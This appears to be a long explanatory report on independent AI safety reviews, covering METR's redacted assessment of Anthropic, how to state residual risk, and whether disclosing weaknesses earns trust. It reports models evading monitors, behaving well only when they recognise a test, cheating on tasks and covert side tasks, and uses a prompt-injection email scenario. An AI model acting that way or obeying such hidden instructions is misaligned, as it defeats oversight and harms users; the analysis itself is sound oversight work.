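Employees can tell a reviewer about problems that no document describes. They may know that a test failed twice before it passed, or that colleagues routinely ignore an alarm. A reviewer who doesn't know about a problem can't request the records that would prove it. This is why METR wants to interview staff in private, without a manager listening.

Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from discussions with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

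Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will know that something is missing, but they might never learn that it concerned a monitor.

Such a rule has some merit, because the engineer might have been wrong or have repeated a rumour, and readers can rely more on a formal statement that the company stands behind. The rule also makes a published remark less likely to identify the person who made it. But it is least helpful when a company has kept poor records or disputes what its staff say, which is when testimony is most valuable. Asking for an attestation could also expose the source if only three people knew about the monitor. A reviewer can reduce this risk by asking about several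 matters at once and looking for documents before approaching the company.

Private interviews help only if employees believe they won't lose their jobs for speaking candidly. Otherwise, a reviewer may hear no complaints and mistake this for evidence that nothing is wrong. The reviewer should therefore ask what staff may discuss, and publish any restrictions along with the number of interviews.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

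METR published its most difficult case on 5 November 2026, after spending about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Such a speedup matters because a company that uses AI to build better AI might develop dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it received from Anthropic. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and its own analyses. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even METR.

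METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the project's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The project was separate from the embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in October, which had narrower redaction terms, so it is unclear how much more METR could have published under those terms.

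METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Together with notes elsewhere in the report, the table covers every redaction that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can therefore see where a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, which they couldn't do if the redactions were unmarked. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly. METR also found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

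Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

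If a new training technique made research much faster, publishing it could speed up every competitor. That is a serious safety reason to withhold it, but a developer protecting its commercial advantage would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. The case for withholding is also stronger for a description of the technique than for a rough estimate of its effect, because a competitor would learn more from the description. Even the estimate, though, could help a competitor work out where to look.

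### What a reader can conclude

METR's three main conclusions deserve different amounts of confidence, because the public can see different amounts of the evidence for each.

The best-supported claim is that Anthropic's models have been improving faster. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump with no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Those scores come from Anthropic, so readers have to trust the company's data as well as METR's analysis.

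METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of the speedup is harder to check. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff reported that AI helped them enormously, but METR found these reports hard to interpret, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

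Readers should be most cautious about conclusions on future progress. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's own view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its latest assessment. Readers without that information have even less reason to be confident about whether progress will continue.

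Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but the redacted evidence does not necessarily all point to faster progress. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The number of redactions is also a poor guide to how alarming the evidence is, because a company would protect valuable trade secrets whether they were alarming or not.

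One reason to trust METR's judgement here is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. McCandlish also agreed with many of the conclusions, but he had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might like to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish that conclusion is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a finding that could hurt the share price. METR's criticism of the August risk report is better evidence, because METR published it even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

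Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had objected to this kind of arrangement six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. An accountant's verdict is useful to people who never see the ledgers, partly because accountants agree on how to read them. AI evaluators don't agree on how to interpret their evidence, so other researchers need to see it to find mistakes and work out better methods.

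Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence that would change a decision, while McCandlish's applies best to technical details that a competitor could copy. A developer could often address both concerns by publishing a range instead of an exact figure, or by setting a date to reconsider each redaction, since most technical secrets lose value as the field advances. It could also show the full report to a second evaluator with no ties to the first, who could check the reasoning without helping competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report. Without an arrangement like these, the company that METR assessed decides how much of the assessment anyone else can check.

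## What a residual risk is and how to state one

A developer has to estimate how much harm a weakness could still do before deciding whether to accept it or whom to tell about it. Suppose an email assistant reads its customers' mail and sends messages for them. An attacker can email a customer and hide instructions to the assistant in the message, such as an order to forward the customer's bank statements. The developer has built a filter that stops most of these emails, so the residual risk comes from the ones it misses.

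### Likelihood and severity

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. *Medical devices* (ISO 14971, 2019) uses nearly identical wording. Both define harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A leaked bank statement may not fit that definition, so an AI developer has to state which harms it is counting.

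Guide 51 divides the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the email assistant, these are how many hostile emails arrive, how often the assistant obeys one, and how often the customer notices in time. An estimate that leaves out any of these can be badly wrong.

The "combination" of likelihood and severity need not be their product. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), which is about robots that keep learning after deployment, argues that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain and repair its effects. A developer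 should therefore report likelihood and severity separately.

The estimate also depends on whose safeguards the developer includes. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, separates the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user adds more. An employer might stop the assistant from sending mail outside the company. If the developer assumes that every employer does this, its estimate will be too low for those that don't.

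### Terms that are easy to confuse

Developers can easily put flaws, accidents and untested features on the same list as residual risks, but they call for different responses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The likelihood and severity of harm after safeguards | Some hostile emails will still cause the assistant to leak private mail |
| Known weakness | A specific flaw, gap or limit that the developer is aware of | The assistant can mistake text in an email for its owner's instructions |
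| Open defeater | An unanswered reason to doubt a step in the safety argument | The people who built the filter also wrote the test emails |
| Past incident | Something that has already gone wrong | In March, the assistant forwarded a payslip to a stranger |
| Untested area | Conditions that the developer knows it has not examined | Hostile emails in Turkish |
| Unknown danger | A route to harm that nobody has thought of | Hidden instructions, before anyone had described the attack |

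A weakness creates a residual risk only if it can lead to harm. If the assistant could only sort mail into folders, its confusion about instructions would matter much less. An incident is evidence about the risk, but the risk may be far smaller after a repair. For an untested area there is no evidence either way, so a developer that writes "no known issues" beside Turkish, which it hasn't tested, wrongly suggests that it looked for problems and found none.

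Some cases fit several rows. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it noted episodes of minor misbehaviour by the model that Anthropic's alignment assessment (its tests for unwanted behaviour) had not caught. Each episode is a past incident. Together they gave METR the impression that similar behaviour might remain undetected, which would be an unknown danger. They also cast doubt on the assessment, and that doubt is an open defeater until Anthropic answers it. A developer that recorded only the episodes would leave out the more important problem, which is that its assessment may be missing misbehaviour.

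A list of known problems never covers the whole residual risk. Residual risk can contain unidentified risk, according to a note from the standard ISO Guide 73 reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's glossary entry *Residual Risk*. Developers can sometimes put a limit on part of it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) deals with the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. Many types seen exactly once suggest that others remain unseen. A classic estimate of this chance divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions, so six such types in 3,000 sessions would suggest a 0.2% chance.

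The paper checks such methods by simulation, drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a known collection of 4,961, repeating this 1,000 times, and comparing each estimate with the true share of failures not yet seen. A developer has no such collection of future sessions. The methods also estimate only how often new failures will appear, not how bad they will be.

Anthropic made a much stronger claim in April 2026, when it concluded that its Mythos Preview model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Redwood Research questioned whether Anthropic's assessment was reliable enough to support that conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment in the model. Even if that is right, the assessment could still have missed it, and Anthropic's conclusion rules out this residual risk.

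### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the developer sends the assistant 300 hostile emails and it obeys none of them. If the assistant obeys a share p of such emails, the chance that it obeys none of the 300 is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If attackers send 20,000 similar emails over the next six months, about 200 would succeed at that upper bound.

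The figure of 200 is the upper end of the range, and the true number could be zero. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. The developer would need about 60,000 clean tests to lower it to one success in 20,000 emails.

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 299 tests for a failure rate of 1%, and credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Clean results are much less informative about rarer failures. For example, a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely if a model fails once in 1,000 attempts as if it fails once in 2,000, so it barely helps a developer decide between the two rates.

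The bound also depends on assumptions that often fail in AI testing, such as that future emails will be like the test emails. Real attackers change their emails after a failure and copy whatever works. If one of them finds an email that succeeds half the time and shares it, 20,000 copies could cause 10,000 leaks. This wouldn't contradict the test results, because the tests covered different emails.

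The tests must also be independent. If the developer wrote 30 emails and reworded each one ten times, and the assistant treats all versions of an email alike, the developer has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%, or 1,900 of the 20,000 emails.

Evaluation awareness has a similar effect. If the assistant recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 60 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The bound is then about 4.9%, or nearly 1,000 emails. If it recognises every test, a clean result sets no limit on its ordinary failure rate, and running more tests of the same kind won't help. The developer usually doesn't know how many tests the assistant recognised, so the developer can't correct the bound.

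Improving a test can be more useful than running more tests. Kaur imagines an attack that would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt would provide about as much evidence that a system is acceptable as passing 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark aimed at one-in-1,000 failures. Kaur chose the percentages for illustration and works for a security company that may benefit from this conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, but to use the result, a developer would have to know how often its attack breaks acceptable and unsafe systems.

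### A complete entry

According to van Lier and colleagues' summary, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework calls on organisations to document, communicate and monitor residual risks, and to compare them with a stated tolerance. The table shows an entry that would do this for the email assistant. All the details are invented.

| Part of the entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The assistant can mistake text in an incoming email for its owner's instructions. |
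| Conditions | The assistant has permission to read and send mail, the filter misses a hostile email, and the customer approves the outgoing message. |
| Evidence | None of 300 separately written attacks worked on the current version. In a drill, 100 of 400 customers approved a message they should have stopped. |
| Estimate and range | Between 0 and about 60 leaks in six months, if attackers send 20,000 emails like those in the tests. We have no estimate for attackers who adapt. |
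| Safeguards | A filter on incoming mail; customer approval before the assistant writes to a new address. |
| Who is exposed | 50,000 customers, and everyone who has written to them. |
| Who accepted the risk, and why | The head of product safety accepted it until 1 March. The estimate is below the limit of 100 leaks that the board set before testing, and a stronger safeguard will be ready by that date. |
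| Monitoring | Weekly checks of a random sample of messages to new addresses; a form for reporting leaks. |
| Trigger for reopening | A leak by a method absent from the tests, more than five confirmed leaks in a month, or any change to the model, filter or permissions. |

The figure of 60 comes from multiplying the upper bound of 200 successful emails by the share of bad messages that customers might approve. The drill suggests that this share is about 25%, but sampling error could put it as high as 29%, and 29% of 200 is 58. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but an email convincing enough to fool the assistant might also fool the customer. If customers approved every message that the assistant wrongly drafted, the upper figure would be 200, which is above the board's limit. A reviewer can find that problem because the entry includes the evidence as well as the result.

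The trigger matters most when the estimate is weak. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a residual risk is acceptable only while people can revise that judgement, since new uses can create unforeseen risks. "We will keep this under review" is too vague because it doesn't commit the developer to reopening the decision after any particular event.

### Rules for accepting a risk

The board's limit of 100 leaks is a fixed threshold, which is easy to check but gives the developer no reason to improve once leaks are below it. British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the developer could restrict the assistant to addresses that the customer has used before. This would cost £20,000 and prevent 50 leaks, each costing its victims about £2,000.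 The benefit is about £100,000, so the rule requires the safeguard even though the risk was already below the board's limit.

The rule works less well when the company that pays for a safeguard also estimates its value. If an AI developer counted a month's delay as billions in lost revenue, hardly any safeguard that caused a delay would look practicable. The calculation also requires a probability, which nobody can measure well for a catastrophe that has never happened. A fixed ceiling is still useful in such cases because a company can't use the cost of a safeguard to justify exceeding it.

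*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. These limit what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. The paper adds that companies often leave out a safety margin for errors in their assessments. It is also unclear how to combine the results for very different risks. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk as well as each separate one. The overall evaluation matters because ten independent risks of 1 in 1,000 add up to about 1 in 100.

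None of these rules specifies who may accept the risk. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer must set objective criteria for acceptable risk and judge whether a device's residual risks meet them. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly gives the decision to the "risk owner", who can accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. According to the paper, AI developers already make this decision implicitly when they publish system cards or release models. But an implicit decision has no named owner or stated reason, so it is hard to challenge.

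Companies often decide internally whether a residual risk is acceptable for release. Stelling and colleagues quote a developer's framework in which research and product teams review the residual risk assessment before a leadership team asks for more work or approves the release. They found that the framework did not mention a central risk function or internal auditors with a role in AI governance.

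Van Lier and colleagues object that acceptance by a company, a market or even a majority doesn't make a risk ethically acceptable. They ask who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. People who wrote to the assistant's customers never agreed to let it read their messages, and many don't know it exists. Medicine has a partial answer, because a doctor and a patient usually decide whether to use a device after the manufacturer has judged it acceptable, but a bystander harmed by an AI system gets no such choice.

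The developer can reply that it can't ask everyone, and that requiring universal consent would also have prevented cars and electricity. That is a good argument against giving each person a veto, but it doesn't justify letting the company set the limit for everyone else. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the "current values of society", and elected governments have a much better claim than a product team to represent those values. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge their residual risks acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that it doesn't fully determine how providers should decide. Until governments set clearer limits, a developer can at least set its own before it sees the test results, and have someone who does not profit from the release approve the decision.

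### How Anthropic and OpenAI worded their risks

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 put the overall risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic excluded cases in which malicious people play a central role and gave no overall probability.

A reader can use such ratings to follow a trend. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026, it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But a reader can't tell from the ratings whether the risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

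Such words are also easy to mix up. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally described alignment risk as "low". On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Less than two months later, a change from "very low" to "low" marked a real increase in risk.

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The *Safety overview* (2026) describes a specific weakness, that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but does not rate the overall risk. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that told the model to try. It also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

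In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags relied on reading the model's reasoning, poorer detection could explain part of the fall. The overview says that monitorability "has decreased", while the system card describes a "substantial decrease", as The Stack reported.

The two statements are useful for different decisions. A business that relies on reading Astra's reasoning can learn from OpenAI's statement that it needs another check, but not how likely serious harm is or who at OpenAI accepted the risk. A government official can learn from Anthropic's rating that the company considered the risk small, but can't compare that rating with a legal limit of, say, 1 in 10,000. To fill in the entry above, each company would have to add a range, the name of the person who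 accepted the risk, and a trigger for reconsidering it.

### False precision and vague words

Vague ratings can make people appear to agree when they don't. METR endorsed the phrase "very low but not negligible", but Anthropic could have meant 1 in 100,000 and METR 1 in 1,000. In its review of the pilot report, METR said the phrase meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk", which replaces one undefined term with another. A vague rating is also hard to prove wrong. If an incident happened, the company could point out that it had never called the risk negligible.

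Numbers can mislead too. Stating a sabotage risk as "0.037%" would suggest that someone had measured it, when the figure would mostly reflect judgement about how a new kind of system behaves. Once a company publishes a figure, people may also compare it with other figures and forget the assumptions behind it.

A wide range largely avoids both problems. Anthropic could define "very low" as a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 over the next year, and state that the range is a judgement. Readers could then compare the upper end with their own limit, which would build in a safety margin. If the experts who chose the range disagreed widely, knowing that would help a reader decide whether to rely on the system.

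Sometimes a developer can't defend even a range for a risk, such as the risk that attackers will adapt to the email assistant's filter. The developer should then write "unknown" and explain what it would do differently if the risk turned out to be high. If it would withdraw the assistant's permission to send mail, it can ask whether customers need that permission without waiting to find out how high the risk is.

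## Does disclosing a weakness first earn trust?

There are three main arguments for a developer to disclose a known weakness before someone else finds it. People exposed to a risk need the facts to decide whether to take it. Reviewers can use limited time better if they know where the weak points are. And a developer that admits its faults may be easier to believe about everything else. Only this last argument depends on disclosure earning trust. The other two could justify disclosure even if it made the developer look worse.

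### Telling the people who bear the risk

The hypothetical email assistant, which can mistake hidden text in a message for its owner's instructions, illustrates the argument from informed choice:

1. People should be able to decide for themselves whether to take a serious risk.
2. Customers can't decide sensibly about the assistant unless they know about this weakness.
3. If the developer tells them before they start using the assistant, they can act on the information.
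4. The developer should therefore tell them.

A law firm that heard about the weakness in time might let the assistant read mail but not send it.

Many of the people at risk have no decision to make, which is a problem for the first premise. The law firm's clients didn't choose the assistant. If they know about it, they can send their documents another way, but that is closer to self-defence than to consent. With a risk such as sabotage by a frontier model, almost everyone likewise has no choice, and they can't avoid the danger either. In that case, informed choice is a reason to disclose the risk to governments and voters, who can decide on other people's behalf.

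The second premise is false for most faults. Nobody would give up the assistant because it sometimes misspells a name, and a list of 400 such faults would make the serious one harder to spot. The argument therefore applies only to weaknesses that could change somebody's decision. The developer, which would prefer to list few of these, usually judges which weaknesses qualify.

The third premise fails when customers can't tell how the information applies to them. The law firm can't tell from "The assistant may misread some emails" whether to expect one leak a year or one a day. It needs an estimate of how often leaks will happen, the conditions in which the weakness matters, and steps it can take in response. The disclosure is still a success if the firm then trusts the assistant less and uses it less.

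### Telling reviewers where to look

The argument from reviewer attention has three premises: reviewers have too little time to check everything, the developer knows better than they do where its case is weak, and an hour spent on a weak point is worth more than an hour on a strong one. If all three are true, the developer should point out its weak points before the review begins.

Suppose a report makes 20 claims, two of them weak, and a reviewer can check one claim a day for five days. A reviewer who picks claims at random has about a 45% chance of checking at least one weak claim and a 5% chance of checking both. If the developer identifies the weak claims, the reviewer can check both in two days and spend the other three on other claims.

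Time is short in many reviews, but it is only partly true that the developer knows where the weak points are. DeepMind had named only half of the open doubts that reviewers listed about its Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, so a reviewer who relied on DeepMind's list would have missed the rest.

A known weakness is still worth a reviewer's time even though the developer has already found it, because the developer may not know how much it matters. DeepMind had not estimated the size of the risks it named, so an outsider still had plenty to do.

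Being open early also saves reviewers from pursuing points that turn out not to matter. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why. METR also wanted evidence on whether the model reasoned openly about its decision to cheat on tasks it could not complete honestly. METR dropped both objections after Anthropic privately gave it answers that Anthropic could have included in the report.

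The main danger is that reviewers will consider only the weaknesses the developer lists. They can guard against this by writing down their own doubts before reading the developer's list, and by reserving some time to examine claims they choose themselves.

### Why silence can look like bad news

The argument from credibility is that readers who see a developer admit a fault against its own interest will conclude that it is probably honest about other things too. Economists have studied the narrower question of whether a company does better by revealing unflattering information or by keeping quiet.

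*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) conclude that almost everyone should reveal what they privately know about their product's quality. To see why, suppose many developers have systems that range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, but cannot fake a better one. Readers value every silent developer's system at the average quality of all the silent developers' systems.

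If everybody kept quiet, that average would be 50, and every developer with a score above 50 would gain by publishing. Once they publish, the average among the silent developers falls to 25, so those scoring between 25 and 50 publish too. The average then falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain.

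A developer with an embarrassing score of 30 publishes it because readers would otherwise assume a worse one. This is a valid reason to disclose a weakness, whether or not readers admire candour.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that readers know the company has the evidence. Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having tested its system. Some developers then stay silent because they have a bad score, and others because they have no score to publish. Readers can't tell them apart, so a developer can hide a bad score by staying silent.

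The cut-off is the score t at which publishing and staying silent are equally good. Out of every 200 developers, 100 have no evidence, and their systems average 50. Another t developers have evidence but score below t, and their systems average t/2. The average among all the silent developers has to equal t:

(100 × 50 + t × t/2) / (100 + t) = t

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, so t is about 41. If a developer with a score of 5 stays silent, readers will value its system at about 41.

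*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) instead considers what happens when disclosure hurts the discloser, for example because competitors learn from it. If publishing takes 10 points off a developer's payoff, a developer with a score of t gets t − 10 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal at 20, so everyone below 20 stays silent. Readers are right about the silent developers on average, but they can't tell a system that scores 19 from one that scores 1.

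| Assumptions | Who stays silent | How readers value silence |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer has evidence; publishing is free | Only a developer with a score of 0 | 0 |
| Half have evidence; publishing is free | Those without evidence, and those scoring below about 41 | About 41 |
| 90% have evidence; publishing is free | Those without evidence, and those scoring below about 24 | About 24 |
| Every developer has evidence; publishing costs 10 points | Those scoring below 20 | 10 |

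The third row shows why it helps a reviewer to ask whether a test took place. METR's assurance checklist includes a request that developers confirm they ran a certain kind of monitoring, which makes it harder for a developer withholding results to pass as one with nothing to report. But a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test, unless reviewers treat a missing test as bad news too.

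AI safety reports also differ from these models because they contain hundreds of claims instead of one score. A reader has to notice an omission before becoming suspicious of it. METR noticed that the Opus 4.6 report had dropped a claim about other developers' use of Claude, but METR could compare it with the previous year's report.

More importantly, Grossman and Milgrom assume that nobody can lie. Readers in their models never doubt a developer's honesty, so disclosing a weakness can't make them believe its other claims more. The economics shows that revealing a weakness can be better than leaving readers to guess, but it doesn't show that doing so earns trust.

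### Whether people do distrust silence

Unravelling also requires readers to be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate.

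Players with secret numbers mostly showed the good ones and withheld the bad ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on how wrong they had been. The players with the numbers had a fairly accurate idea of how the guessers would react, and withheld numbers to take advantage of it.

Customers of AI companies are probably more like the players who got no feedback, because they read few safety reports and seldom find out what a company left out. Specialist reviewers are likely to be more suspicious, and they can ask questions, which the guessers couldn't. But even reviewers rarely learn about omissions they missed, so experience may teach them less than one would expect.

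### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists have tested whether people think better of someone who admits a weakness. Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging information about their own client before the other side can.

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two mock trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. The damaging evidence about the defendant was absent, raised by the prosecutor, or raised by the defence lawyer and then repeated by the prosecutor. In the second, 148 students heard a negligence case in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's key witness. It was absent, raised by the opposing lawyer, or admitted by the witness himself. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the side it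 hurt brought it up first. The statistical analysis suggested that this was because the students found that side more credible.

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect, but not that credibility explains it. In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams found that it worked on mock jurors even if the lawyer did nothing to play down the evidence. They also found that credibility did not account for the result, according to Kotowski's master's thesis, *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information* (2004). Kotowski thought neither team had measured credibility well enough to be sure. His own experiment, across three settings, did not support his hypotheses.

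The best recent figures come from Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, who pooled six of their own experiments on 1,573 undergraduates in Canada and Spain. They included experiments that had not worked well individually, which makes their average more believable. In the main experiment, 201 students read about a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. They rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9:

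| How the students learned of the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.8 |
| The politician admitted it | 4.8 |
| He admitted it and explained why he was coming forward | 5.6 |
| He admitted it and explained how he had found the problem | 5.7 |

Even the best of these confessions raised his rating only slightly above the middle of the scale. Over all six experiments, confessing first correlated only weakly with trustworthiness (0.13), credibility (0.09) and expertise (0.08). Explaining the confession helped further with trustworthiness and credibility, but not with expertise. That matters for a developer because a safety reviewer cares whether the company is competent as well as honest.

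These figures all compare confessing with being exposed, so they don't show that confessing is better than keeping a secret that never comes out. In the courtroom and political studies that Kotowski reviewed, people did best when the damaging information never appeared. He mentions one exception, an unpublished 1996 study. In it, 70% of participants agreed to a date with someone who admitted having a recently diagnosed but curable sexually transmitted disease, compared with 60% when nobody mentioned the disease and 50% when somebody else revealed it.

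For a purely self-interested developer, whether to disclose a weakness depends on how likely others are to discover it. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer's trust would be 60 if the weakness stayed hidden, 50 if the developer admitted it, and 30 if an outsider exposed it. Admitting it is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above one in three. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which people gave more credit for a confession when the fault would probably have stayed hidden otherwise, so a developer would get the most credit for disclosing a weakness when it has the least selfish reason to do so.

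In the mock trials, jurors gave the same evidence less weight when the defence raised it first. That helps the defendant, but it isn't obviously good for justice. If a developer's admission has the same effect on reviewers, they could give a real weakness less weight than it deserves.

### Admitting the other side's points

A safety report that discusses its own weaknesses resembles what persuasion researchers call a two-sided message, which mentions the case against as well as the case for. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of two-sided and one-sided messages, covering 20,111 people. The average effect was a correlation of −0.002, which is almost zero. They estimated that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.28 to 0.27, so a two-sided message might help noticeably in one case and backfire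 in another.

Part of this variation depends on whether the speaker answers the opposing point. Earlier meta-analyses found that on subjects other than advertising, two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if the speaker answered the objection, and less persuasive if the speaker only mentioned it. So a developer that writes only "our monitoring covers 40% of the agent's activity" may well be less persuasive than if it had left the gap out. It has a better chance if it also explains why the other 60% can't do serious harm. But these studies didn't test whether people were right to be persuaded, and if that explanation isn't true, the developer should disclose the gap without it and accept being less persuasive.

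### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, give the best-known reason to be wary. In their experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the people advised by the second group knew about this conflict of interest, and others did not.

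Advisers inflated their suggestions more after disclosing their conflict of interest. The people they advised allowed for this, but not enough, so their estimates were less accurate than when nobody had told them about the conflict. The advisers also earned more. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the scepticism they expected, and partly because they felt that having warned the other person gave them permission.

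A developer could easily fall into the same habit. After writing a frank chapter on limitations, its staff may feel freer to make bold claims in the summary. Reviewers should therefore check whether a report's conclusions are more confident than its stated limitations justify.

But a conflict of interest is unusually hard to allow for. Someone who learns that an adviser is paid for high estimates knows that the advice is probably too high, but not by how much. METR's readers have the same problem when it warns them that free computing power gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. Disclosures of technical weaknesses can be much more specific. If a developer discloses that its filter misses up to 1% of hostile emails, a customer can calculate how many might get through. The jar experiment is a strong warning against vague disclosures, such as "our staff have a financial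 interest in this release", but a weaker one against disclosures that include the size of the problem.

### The flaw that Anthropic disclosed to METR

At least one documented case shows how expert AI reviewers reacted to such an admission. Anthropic privately admitted flaws in its SHADE-Arena experiments, which had probably overstated how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. In response, METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more about undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

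Both reactions make sense. Suppose a reviewer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful, with flaws in 5% of its experiments, or careless, with flaws in 20%. The reviewer then learns that one particular experiment was flawed. That flaw is four times as likely if the developer is careless, so the chance that the developer is careless rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected share of the other experiments that are flawed rises from 12.5% to 17%.

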